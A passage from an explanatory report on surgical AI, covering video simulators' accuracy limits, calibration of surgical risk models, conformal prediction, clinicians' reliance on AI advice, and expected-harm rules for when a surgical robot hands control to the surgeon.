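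The other failure builds up over time. Each block starts from images the network generated, so any error carries over into the next block. During training, the network saw only real starting images and never had to recover from its own mistakes. Over tens of seconds, the colours drift and the anatomy blurs.

To address the first failure, SurgVista uses software to track points on the instruments and tissue through the training videos, and penalises the network during training if its internal description of a point changes from image to image. To address the second, SurgVista spoils some of the starting images with the network's own prediction errors or with changes in brightness and sharpness, and trains the network to produce the correct video anyway.

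Researchers tested SurgVista on video from prostate removal, gallbladder removal and operations on pigs. Each simulator received a first image and a description of how the instruments would move. Software then tracked points in the generated and real videos. The table gives the percentage of visible points that ended up close to their real positions, averaged over several definitions of "close".

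| Simulator | Instruments, 80 images | Tissue, 80 images | Instruments, 800 images | Tissue, 800 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurgVista | 58% | 55% | 40% | 38% |
| Wan2.1-Control | 52% | 50% | 28% | 32% |
| SurgSora | 27% | 31% | 8% | 9% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 10% | 31% | 4% | 12% |

SurgVista was the most accurate, but its tissue accuracy fell by almost a third over the longer videos. The long test used only 21 clips, compared with 111 for the short one. Pan and colleagues report that SurgVista still has trouble with large deformations and very fine manipulation. Freeing and lifting a kidney involves large deformations, and sewing it up requires very fine manipulation.

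### Why a realistic image can be a wrong prediction

The benchmark also scored how smoothly each video moved. On the short clips, HunyuanVideo-1.5 tied with SurgVista at 99.14 out of 100, although it put only 10% of the instrument points in the right place. It could hardly have done better on position because it had received the movements only as text, but its smoothness score did not reflect these errors. SurgVista's smoothness score was slightly higher on the long videos than on the short ones, even though its accuracy had dropped.

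*How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?*, a 2025 study by Chen, Xu and colleagues, found a similar gap. The researchers gave Veo-3, Google's general video model, a single image from an operation and had it generate the next eight seconds. Four surgeons compared the results with the real video and scored them from 1 to 5. For keyhole removal of the womb, the score for appearance fell only slightly, from 3.72 after one second to 3.56 after eight, while the score for how the tissue responded fell from 3.06 to 1.64. In one generated neurosurgical video, a suction tool dragged away a whole block of foam instead of drawing fluid from its surface.

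Veo-3 had no special training in surgery and did not receive the planned movements, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best simulators of late 2026 perform. The gap was much smaller in *SurgTransfer* (2026), where five surgeons gave a surgical model 3.42 for appearance and 3.23 for surgical intent.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SurgGenesis*, measured how much of their simulator's error came from image compression rather than from incorrect predictions. The simulator works on compressed images, so they compressed the real future images and restored them. The restored images differed from the originals by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the simulator's predictions for five seconds ahead differed by 0.189. Most of the error therefore came from predicting the future incorrectly, which sharper images would not have fixed.

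Some errors are unavoidable because the camera image lacks the necessary information. Suppose two kidneys look identical on the surface, but an artery runs 3 mm below the planned cut in one and 10 mm below it in the other. A simulator that receives only the image and the movements cannot distinguish them. It may generate a realistic video of a clean cut for both, which would be dangerously wrong for one patient. A patient model built from a CT scan can at least include the artery if the scan shows it.

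### Ranking policies before laboratory tests

The evidence best supports using video simulators to decide which policies to try first on a real robot. A mistake at this stage wastes laboratory time but does not injure anyone. The simulator's tendency to score policies too highly also matters less, because a bias that raises every policy's score equally does not change their ranking.

The ranking still contains errors. To measure them, researchers find, for each policy, the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then average these differences. The average was 10 percentage points for Cosmos-Surg-dVRK with automatic judging and 23 for Cosmos-H-Dreams. Developers should therefore test several of the top-ranked policies in the laboratory rather than only the first.

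Simulator results for new kinds of policy need more caution. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a review of video models, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. For example, a policy that often misses the needle would score well if the simulator kept wrongly placing the needle in its gripper.

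### Why average success hides rare injuries

If a policy tears an artery once in 200 operations, a simulator that never shows a tear would overestimate the policy's success rate by only half a percentage point. That error would be hard to notice next to the 14-point bias in Cosmos-Surg-dVRK. Real trials would also be slow to reveal it, since ten attempts would have only about a 5% chance of including a tear.

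A success rate also treats all failures alike. A policy that drops the needle in 10% of runs ranks below one that tears an artery in 2%, though a surgeon would much prefer the first.

The simulator may also have been trained without any examples of injuries. The gallbladder recordings used to train Cosmos-Surg-dVRK include successes and recoveries from small mistakes but no failed attempts, and they show ex vivo organs, which do not bleed. Its 8-out-of-9 result therefore does not show whether it could predict bleeding. To test that, researchers would need recordings of real injuries so they could give the simulator the movements that caused each injury and check whether the injury appears in its video.

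### Generating training data

Surgical video is plentiful, but few recordings include data on the robot's movements. In *Cosmos-H-Surgical*, He, Guo and colleagues (2025) generated videos of a robot picking up a needle and passing it to its other arm, then used a second network to estimate the movements that would have produced each video. They trained policies on 56 or 560 of these videos along with 5, 10 or 20 real demonstrations. Adding the videos brought the policies' predicted movements closer to those in 40 held-out demonstrations, and 560 videos helped more than 56.

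He and colleagues did not report how often these policies completed the task on a robot. This omission is serious because Yee and colleagues found that a closer match to recordings does not guarantee a safer policy.

Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical WAM*, measured task success, mainly in a physics simulator. They used real surgical video rather than generating more. Their single network predicts both future images and the robot's movements, so it can first learn from video that has no movement data. Starting with this video raised average success on four tasks from 63.5% to 77.8%, but the benefit depended on when training stopped. In one test, the version trained on video first reached 86%, then fell to 34% with further training. For real robot recordings, Bao and colleagues report a similar trend but give no success rates.

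Generated video may also add little new information. Zhong and colleagues used it to give a network more examples of the rare surgical actions it was learning to recognise. The network scored 0.1823, compared with 0.1815 when they repeated the real examples instead. Generated data still looks worth trying when real demonstrations are scarce, provided that developers test the resulting policy on a robot.

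### Checking the next action on a patient

A fast simulator could in principle show a surgeon the likely result of a cut before the robot makes it. Cosmos-H-Dreams is already fast enough to simulate several movements in under a second. But Gamazo Tejero and colleagues mention previewing cuts only as a distant prospect that would need much more accurate and better-tested models.

This use requires the simulator to be right about one patient and one movement, while the correlations above describe averages over many attempts. *WorldLine* (2026) tested simulators on individual attempts by general-purpose robots. A separate AI model watched the simulated video of each attempt and judged whether it had succeeded. With the best simulator, the model was right 74% of the time. Some of the errors may have come from the judging model rather than the simulator, but an error rate of about one in four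 would be far too high for approving cuts.

*Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the wider field and found only 14 studies that met its strict definition of a medical world model. Most work relied on past records, covered a single task or had not reached patients. No study described here has shown that a video simulator can safely be used to approve a surgical action on a living patient.

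A video simulator might be useful for warning about plans sooner than for approving them. If the generated video shows the blade entering an artery, pausing takes a few seconds. But a video that shows no problems is a poor reason to cut when it comes from a simulator with a known bias towards success. FoMo-FD, a failure detector, uses a related model as an alarm while the robot is operating.

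## Presenting predicted outcomes as probabilities

A simulated cut, whether presented as a video or as a margin in millimetres, shows one possible outcome. A surgeon choosing between plans also needs to know how likely each outcome is. "An 8% risk" means little unless the surgeon also knows what the risk is of, what period it covers, and what it would be under the alternative.

### Matching the prediction to the decision

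A patient with a kidney tumour and their surgeon face at least three decisions, and each needs a different prediction.

| Decision | Outcome to predict | Time horizon | Alternative to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to operate | Death or serious complications, and spread of the cancer | 30 days for complications, years for the cancer | Watching the tumour with repeated scans |
| Which operation | Cancer left behind, complications and remaining kidney function | 30 days for complications, a year or more for the rest | Removing the whole kidney |
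| Whether to make the next cut | Cutting into the tumour or an artery | The next minute or so | Measuring again, or leaving the cut to the surgeon |

The time horizon alone can determine which option looks safer. Over 30 days, watching the tumour will nearly always look safer than surgery, because surgery usually causes harm early, while cancer causes it over years.

The chance that a patient's glomerular filtration rate will stay at or above 45 millilitres per minute is more useful to a surgeon than the average loss of kidney function. This rate is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. *Predictive model validation of new baseline renal function in southern Chinese patients* cites evidence that patients whose kidney disease results from surgery tend to have stable function and good survival if their rate settles at 45 or more.

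### Where the probability comes from

Simulation is one source of these probabilities. In the earlier worked example, the margin fell below 1 mm in 0.8% of simulated operations. That share covers only what the simulator includes, so it is not yet the patient's risk. If the gripper slips in 2% of real operations but never in the simulator, the 0.8% does not account for those slips.

Results from real operations can correct the simulator's predicted probabilities. Suppose the simulator had predicted about a 1% chance of too thin a margin in each of 1,000 operations, and the margin was too thin in 30 of them. The best estimate for the next patient with a 1% prediction would be about 3%. No robot that plans its own cuts in soft tissue has a record like that yet.

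The other source is past cases. If eight of 100 similar patients had a serious complication, the estimated risk is 8%. Statistical models refine this by weighing many features of the patient at once, but comparisons between operations can still mislead. Ergin, Ergin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-Center External Validation and Calibration of the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* that surgeons choose different bowel operations for different patients, so a difference in complications may reflect the reasons for the choice. Similarly, if surgeons remove the whole kidney mostly when the tumour is large or awkward, a raw comparison of the two operations partly reflects differences between the tumours.

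The kidney patient needs both sources, because a tissue simulation can estimate a margin but not the chance of pneumonia. *External validation of the preoperative risk evaluation for partial nephrectomy (PREP) score* puts the complication rate of robot-assisted tumour removal at up to 30%, and notes that general health seems to predict complications better than tumour anatomy. It also cites evidence that elaborate anatomical scores predict no better than tumour size alone. Even an excellent patient model could therefore leave much of the patient's risk unexplained.

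### Discrimination, calibration and the Brier score

Discrimination is how well a model gives higher risks to patients who go on to have the complication than to those who do not. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the complication received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

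Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The Brier score combines the two in one measure of error:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of patients, pᵢ is the predicted probability for patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if the complication happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose 100 patients have the same operation, and 50 of them are fit and 50 are frail. Five of the fit patients and 15 of the frail patients have a serious complication.

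| Model | Risk given to fit patients | Risk given to frail patients | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 0.66 | 0.150 |
| B | 2% | 6% | 0.66 | 0.182 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.160 |

Model B ranks patients exactly as well as model A, but it predicts a 6% risk for frail patients whose actual risk is 30%. A hospital with its own records could correct this by multiplying model B's predictions by five. Model C's predictions are right on average but useless for telling patients apart, which this kind of adjustment can't fix.

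The Brier score can make a model look better than it is when the complication is rare. If 2% of patients get an infection, predicting a 2% risk for everyone scores about 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0. *Do Publicly Available Risk Calculators Apply to Adult Spinal Deformity Surgery?* treats low Brier scores as a sign of good calibration. But one calculator in that study scored 0.02 for serious complications even though its predicted rates differed substantially from the real ones.

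A model can also rank patients well without producing probabilities. Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, tested a model that predicts death in hospital after surgery, running it live at a medical centre in Los Angeles. Its AUC was 0.87. Its output is a number from 0 to 1 but is not meant as a probability, and the researchers warn that a score above 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of death. At the cut-off they used to measure its accuracy, only 5.8% of the patients it flagged died. Its Brier score was 0.124, much worse than the score of about 0.015 that would have come from giving every patient the average risk of 1.56%. A surgeon who read the output as a percentage would have been badly misled about patients' risk of death.

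### A range for one patient

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around its next prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the standard version. For kidney function after surgery, with an error allowance of 10%, it would work like this:

1. Finish training the model and leave it unchanged.
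2. Take 39 past patients whose data played no part in the training. These are the calibration cases.
3. For each one, calculate the difference between the predicted and actual kidney function, ignoring its sign.
4. Sort the 39 errors from smallest to largest.
5. Calculate (39 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 36, and use the 36th smallest error as the bound.
6. For the next patient, add the bound to the prediction and subtract it to get the range.

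If the 36th smallest error is 9 and the model predicts a filtration rate of 62, the range is 53 to 71.

The method works because it ranks the errors by size. If the new patient is like the other 39, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 40, so the chance that it is among the 36 smallest is 36/40, or 90%. This holds however poor the model is, because larger errors produce a wider range. Engineers can use the same rule to set alarm thresholds for a robot in motion.

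For a yes-or-no outcome, the method produces a set of answers instead of a range. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026), which predicts deaths in hospital, lists what the set may contain: one answer, both (the model cannot distinguish between them), or neither.

A small error allowance requires many cases. With 39 patients and an allowance of 1%, the rule requires the 40th smallest of 39 errors, which does not exist. The team would need at least 99 patients. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a similar shortage with a related method for medical images. The method could certify a 5% limit on severe errors in two of three settings, but could not certify a 1% limit in any of them. The data included too few severe cases to certify the 1% limit even if the method had made no errors.

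### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines as the condition that reordering the cases, including the new one, would not change their joint probability distribution. In practice, the new patient must come from the same population as the calibration cases and receive the same kind of treatment. Using the robot at a different hospital or updating its software could break this condition.

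The loss can be severe. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied the method to models that predict the risk of kidney disease. The sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but in a different patient population they did so only 22–25% of the time. Two of the models still gave a single definite answer for at least 99% of patients, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* reported a smaller loss for a model that sorts pancreatic tumours into types. Coverage in a new group of patients was about 85% against a target of 95%, even after a correction for the differences between the groups.

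According to the kidney disease study, such a fall in coverage is a useful warning that the model is operating outside its valid domain. That is true, but a hospital can only measure coverage once it knows the outcomes, so the warning comes after surgeons have used the predictions.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% coverage is an average over patients. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A method whose ranges are always right for group A and always wrong for group B still has 90% coverage. Group B could be patients with only one kidney, for whom a wrong prediction matters most. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the stated coverage for each individual without further assumptions about the data. A team can calibrate separately for patients with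 one kidney if it has data from enough of them.

Coverage also depends on which 39 patients happened to be in the calibration set. Nine times in ten, a set of that size will produce true coverage between about 81% and 96%, according to the formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give. With 1,000 cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

### How risk models perform at new hospitals

The best-known surgical risk model is the American College of Surgeons' free online calculator. According to *About the ACS Risk Calculator*, it uses 20 facts about the patient and the code of the planned operation to predict up to 19 outcomes within 30 days. In *The Accuracy of the NSQIP Universal Surgical Risk Calculator*, Cohen, Liu and colleagues used about five million patient records to train and validate a machine-learning version.

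Large internal evaluations of the calculator found good accuracy, but its developers, Cohen, Liu and colleagues, acknowledge in *An Examination of American College of Surgeons NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator Accuracy* that outsiders' studies on other data have been inconsistent and tend to be unfavourable.

Ergin and colleagues tested the current version on 198 emergency operations for bowel cancer at one hospital in Istanbul. It predicted 24.3 deaths, and 25 patients died. Its AUC for death was 0.88. But it predicted 14 cases of pneumonia when there were 50, and 25 wound infections when there were 80. It ranked patients fairly well by their risk of pneumonia (AUC 0.77), so a hospital could use local data to correct those figures. For wound infections, its ranking was barely better than chance (AUC 0.54).

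Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the hospital's doctors did not necessarily diagnose infections by the calculator's criteria. Local practice also matters. The calculator predicted that 56 patients would go on to a nursing or rehabilitation facility, but only four did, probably more because of where patients in Istanbul recover than because of their health.

Machine-learning models can still misstate patients' risks. Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, studied 35,702 patients at three Japanese hospitals. They trained three kinds of model on data from two hospitals and tested them on the third, repeating this for each combination. The AUC was 0.78–0.79 with data from before surgery and 0.81–0.82 with data from the operation and the next six hours. Only the predictions made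 before surgery can inform the decision to operate. Overall, the predicted risks were too high and too extreme. At one hospital, though, two of the models that used the later data were close to ideal, and the third's predictions were not extreme enough. All three hospitals belong to one medical school, so an unrelated hospital would be a harder test.

*A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts the risk of a long hospital stay for patients having a weakened aorta repaired. The model was almost perfectly calibrated at the hospital where it was developed. At a second hospital it consistently underestimated the risk, although it still ranked patients well.

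A model can perform well beyond the hospitals where it was trained when all the hospitals record outcomes in the same way. The American College of Surgeons reports on a model of kidney injury after surgery that researchers trained on 59,706 cases in Tennessee and tested on 980,323 from the College's wider database. It had an AUC of 0.87–0.88 and strong calibration. Both sets of cases came from the same registry, which removes the mismatch in definitions that complicated the Istanbul study.

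*Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis and related infections after abdominal surgery, found that studies reported calibration less consistently than discrimination. It also describes a model that improved after developers adapted it to each hospital's past records. A hospital adopting one of these models should expect to do the same with its own records, then test the adapted version on new patients.

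### Whether predictions improve decisions

A well-calibrated probability helps patients only if clinicians make better decisions with it, and the evidence for that is weak. In the randomised trial *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024), 89 clinicians estimated risks for 5,071 surgical patients, with or without a model's predictions. Those who saw the predictions agreed with the model more, but they predicted deaths no better (AUC 0.79 against 0.78). They predicted kidney injury slightly better (0.73 against 0.69), but the difference could be due to chance. The live system in Los Angeles produced no significant change in mortality either, though clinicians reported acting on only 35 patients, too few to test its effect properly.

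Wrong advice can make clinicians much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment where 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the experiment shows how much clinicians can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice.

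Supporting evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right, the AI was wrong, and a source seemed to support the AI, the physician kept the right answer in only eight of 23 cases. When no source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, physicians kept the right one in 23 of 25 cases. The numbers are small, and the errors with apparent support may have been more plausible. But these physicians had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, so asking surgeons to write down their own estimate before they see the model's would not be enough protection.

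Clinicians can also ignore good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time.

Surgeons can also be misled by plausible answers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which surgeons rated language models' answers to complex heart cases, then could revise their ratings after seeing experts' answers. They withdrew approval in 7.6% of their ratings and added it in 2.6%, which suggests that they had accepted wrong reasoning more often than they had rejected sound reasoning.

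The format of the advice matters. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) randomised 228 critical care physicians to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. The cases were hard, and the AI was often wrong.

Physicians chose the best treatment 56% of the time when the AI gave one recommendation, 48% when it gave several options and 43% when it gave options to avoid. Without AI, they chose it 47% of the time, and no format was significantly better than that. Following the single recommendation every time would have led to the best treatment in 32% of cases, so physicians often improved on bad advice, usually by choosing a treatment close to it. Some who saw several options were frustrated by opposing suggestions with similar confidence.

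This is a reason not to simply list alternatives. But that study presented the options without comparing outcomes such as complications and kidney function, and a surgeon would need that comparison to weigh them. These experiments also don't settle whether showing a range works better than showing a single number.

### A display for the kidney operation

A planning system could show the surgeon something like this before the operation. The figures are invented and apply to one patient.

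| | Remove only the tumour | Remove the whole kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer at the cut surface | 4 in 100 patients (could be 2 to 9) | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| Serious complication within 30 days | 8 in 100 (could be 5 to 13) | 6 in 100 (could be 4 to 10) |
| Filtration rate after a year | 62 (9 times in 10, between 53 and 71) | 41 (9 times in 10, between 33 and 49) |
| Assumption that matters most | The tumour is within 3 mm of its position in the model | The other kidney is healthy |
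| How to check it | Ultrasound before the first deep cut | A test of each kidney's function |
| What the model cannot assess | Arteries too small for the scan, and growth of the tumour since the scan | Later illnesses that damage the other kidney |

Both columns use the same outcomes, periods and "in 100" format, so the surgeon can compare them directly. The ranges need different wording because they mean different things. "Could be 2 to 9" expresses epistemic uncertainty about the true frequency. "Between 53 and 71" is the range in which this patient's result should fall, so it also includes aleatoric uncertainty.

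Given their ranges, the complication rates are too close to tell apart, and the display should show this. The surgeon can then focus on kidney function, which would probably be below 45 after removal of the whole kidney. Extra digits would obscure this difference between the outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability with two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify.

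The rows on assumptions matter most when the model is wrong. A surgeon cannot check "4 in 100" by looking at the patient, but can check the tumour's position with ultrasound. If the tumour is 6 mm from its position in the model, none of the predictions in that column are valid.

Surgeons have no time to read a table during the operation. One line about the next cut would be enough, giving the chance of a dangerous error, the assumption behind that estimate and the alternative. How high the chance must be before the robot stops is a separate decision.

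### What to tell the patient

The American College of Surgeons intends its risk calculator partly for informed consent, in which a patient agrees to an operation after hearing its risks and alternatives. The College cautions on the calculator's page, *Welcome to the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, that the percentages are only estimates. Ergin and colleagues conclude that larger studies are needed before the probabilities can reliably inform individual patients having emergency bowel cancer surgery.

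Risk is harder to estimate for an AI-made plan because the calculator's figures come from operations that surgeons planned and, almost always, performed. Operations in which a robot chooses and makes its own cuts belong to a different population, so the first patients to have them are not exchangeable with the patients in the calculator's data. Quoting the usual complication rate to these first patients would be wrong, and adjusting it by guesswork would be little better. The surgeon can give the usual rate as the risk of the conventional operation and say that nobody yet knows the rate for the new one.

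The patient should also hear which decisions the software makes, which movements the robot carries out, and who can stop it. The evidence should be just as plain. For the kidney-cutting robot that Kilmer and colleagues built, it would be accurate today to say that it removed eight out of eight tumours from artificial kidneys, that a supervisor rejected about one plan in five, and that it has never operated on a living person. Saying only that "the AI has a 100% success rate" would leave out the small number of tests, the artificial kidneys and the supervisor's role.

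Finally, the patient and the surgeon need to agree beforehand on what happens if the plan fails halfway, because the patient can't be asked during the operation. If the tumour turns out to lie too close to an artery, the safest course may be to remove the whole kidney, but some patients would accept a higher risk of leaving cancer behind to keep the kidney.

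## Deciding when the surgeon should take over

Whether the robot should make a cut depends on the forecast chance of a mistake (for example, a 2% chance of cutting into the tumour), how much harm the mistake would do, and whether the surgeon would be less likely to make it. Deferral is the system's decision to leave a choice or an action to a human, and handover is the transfer of control that follows.

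### Comparing the expected harm

The expected harm of an action is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. Call the harm H, the robot's probability of a mistake p_R and the surgeon's p_S. Handing over also has a cost c of its own, such as extra minutes with the kidney's artery clamped. The robot should defer when

p_R H > p_S H + c.

If the surgeon is less likely to err than the robot, this is the same as H > c / (p_R − p_S).

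Suppose the robot would make a mistake 2% of the time and the surgeon 1%, and a handover causes 0.5 units of harm. The units are arbitrary, as long as all harm is measured on the same scale.

| Harm of a mistake | Expected harm if the robot continues | Expected harm if the surgeon takes over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 2.0 | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Hand over |
| 10 units | 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | Continue |

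The threshold is 0.5 / (0.02 − 0.01) = 50 units. A team therefore only has to agree on whether cutting into a tumour is more than 100 times as bad as a handover, not exactly how bad it is. They still have to put cancer, lost kidney function and lost time on one scale, which is a value judgement that should include the patient's preferences.

The error probabilities are the same in both rows, so a rule based on uncertainty alone would treat the two cases alike. Such a rule could also hand over the wrong task. Suppose the robot fumbles one in ten attempts to pull fat off the kidney and the surgeon one in twenty, and a fumble does 1 unit of harm. The expected harm is 0.1 if the robot continues and 0.55 if it hands over. Beside the artery, the robot might err in only 0.8% of cuts and the surgeon in 0.2%, but if a mistake there does 200 units of harm, the expected harm is 1.6 if the robot continues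 and 0.9 if it hands over. The robot should therefore keep pulling the fat and hand over the cut, even though it fails more often with the fat.

Much of the research on deferral uses a simpler rule. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard system as deferring when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. That rule treats all mistakes as equally bad and handovers as having no downside, so it would defer in both rows of the table.

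Mou and colleagues also object that most systems treat the expert's reliability as fixed. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of cancer-free cases read as cancer-free) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In the worked case, a rise in the surgeon's error probability from 1% to 1.6% would be enough to reverse the decision at 100 units, because the expected loss from handing over would then be 2.1.

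### Mistakes that can be undone

The harm of a mistake depends on whether anyone can put it right. If the robot notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes at a small cost h, and the rest do the full harm H, the average harm of a mistake is

r h + (1 − r) H.

With H at 100 units, h at 1 and 95% of mistakes repaired, the average is about 6 units. This is far below the dividing line of 50, so the robot should continue, assuming the surgeon's mistakes are equally repairable. If the robot repairs fewer than about half of its mistakes, it should hand over. This is why frequent wrong corrections were acceptable when SRT-H, the gallbladder system, was positioning a gripper but would not have been when it was cutting.

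A mistake is repairable only if someone notices it in time, and gallbladder surgery shows how rarely that may happen. The surgeon should cut the cystic duct, which joins the gallbladder to the main duct carrying bile from the liver to the intestine. Cutting the main duct instead is a serious injury. According to *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025*, doctors can increasingly treat minor bile leaks without another operation, but a severed main duct requires complex reconstruction. *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (Way, Stewart and colleagues, 2003) analysed 252 injuries from keyhole operations. The surgeon noticed the problem early enough to limit the damage in only 15 of them.

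### Pausing, measuring or taking a smaller step

Besides continuing or handing over, the robot can gather more information. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* treats this as another possible action with its own downside. The value of a measurement is how much it improves the average result of the decision. *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (2025), a study from a very different field, compares this value with the cost of measuring to decide whether the measurement is worthwhile.

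Suppose the robot's 2% error probability is an average over two situations. In four patients out of five, the tumour is where the patient model shows it, and the probability is 0.5%. In the fifth, the tumour has shifted, and the probability is 8%. Taking an ultrasound image adds 0.3 units of harm through lost time and always shows which situation applies. With H at 100 units, the robot should continue if the tumour is in place (0.5 units of expected harm) and hand over if it has shifted (1.5 units). The average expected harm is 0.7 units, or 1.0 with the ultrasound included, which is lower than for handing over at once (1.5) or continuing without the image (2.0).

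Pausing helps only if something will change in the meantime, such as smoke clearing or an assistant wiping the lens. While the artery is clamped, a pause also prolongs the time the tissue goes without blood, and stopping halfway through a cut that is bleeding may do more harm than finishing it.

A smaller, reversible step can provide information while limiting the damage. Before cutting a vessel, the robot could clamp it temporarily so the surgeon can use dye to check which tissue loses its blood supply. Zhao and colleagues' skull-milling robot works similarly, milling a little and then testing the bone. This approach takes longer because each small step needs its own check.

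### When the error probability is itself uncertain

The robot will rarely know its error probability exactly. This uncertainty does not affect a single choice between continuing and handing over if the average probability stays the same. In the ultrasound example, the expected harm of continuing is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.0 units, the same as if the probability were 2% in every patient. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) calls this way of choosing ambiguity neutrality, meaning that the decision maker perceives the uncertainty but decides as if relying on a single model.

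The spread does matter when the robot can gather information. If the probability were 2% in every patient, the ultrasound could never change the decision, and its 0.3 units would be wasted. The ultrasound is worth having only because the 2% is an average over a safe situation and a dangerous one. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is useful in practice because it helps the robot judge when more information could change the decision.

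The possibility that the model is wrong can also change the decision. Suppose a mistake would do 40 units of harm and the model's estimated probability of one is 2%. The expected harm is then 0.8 units if the robot continues and, say, 0.9 if it hands over, so it should narrowly continue. But if there is also a 1% chance of a problem outside the model, such as a badly calibrated camera, that would make the robot err half the time, the average error probability rises to about 2.5%. The expected harm of continuing rises to about 1.0, and the robot should hand over. The developers have to estimate that 1% from test results or judgement, because the model's output does not include it.

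A worst-case rule is more cautious. It compares the options using the worst probability in each one's plausible range. Suppose the range is 0.5–8% for the robot and 0.5–2% for the surgeon. With a harm of 10 units, the worst case is 0.8 for continuing and 0.7 for handing over, so this rule favours handing over, although the averages did not. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* describes a related result for the sets of answers that conformal prediction produces. If a cautious decision maker knows only the set and its coverage, the best strategy is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. If the set for a tube contains both "cystic duct" and "main bile duct", the robot should not cut it.

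The weakness of worst-case rules is that the decision depends entirely on the ends of the range. If the robot's range were wide enough, it would hand over almost every step. The comparison is also unfair if the team uses the worst case for the robot and the average for the surgeon.

### Learned deferral and uncertainty thresholds

There are two main ways to build a system that defers. The first, learned deferral, is to train a neural network with "defer" as one of its possible answers and penalise it for both mistakes and deferrals. The second is to train an ordinary network, measure how uncertain each of its answers is, and defer when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

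Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned deferral methods with five measures of uncertainty. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the back of the eye. They used 101,442 photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and held back a tenth for testing. Deferring the right images should raise a system's accuracy on the rest, so they measured that accuracy at different deferral rates. They gave equal weight to accuracy on the group of images with glaucoma and the group without it.

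On familiar images, both learned methods at first deferred images they would have got wrong, but one got worse once it deferred about 15% of images, and the other at about 40%. The researchers had to retrain each method for every new deferral rate, and small changes in the penalty for deferring caused large changes in how often the method deferred. One method had also learned the shortcut of deferring mostly images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

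Three of the uncertainty measures worked as intended, including the simplest, which uses the network's own output score. A popular method that switches off random parts of the network did not, and its accuracy fell as it deferred more. The networks were overconfident, so most uncertainty values clustered near zero, and a slight change in the threshold could suddenly make a system defer everything.

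The researchers then made the test images unfamiliar by adding blur or noise. Blur had little effect, but with noise only two methods still deferred sensibly, both of which represent uncertainty about the network's weights. One of the learned methods consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly. Uncertainty thresholds therefore look like the better starting point, but the evidence comes from one dataset, and no system classified photographs from a camera not used for the training data well enough for deferral to be tested meaningfully.

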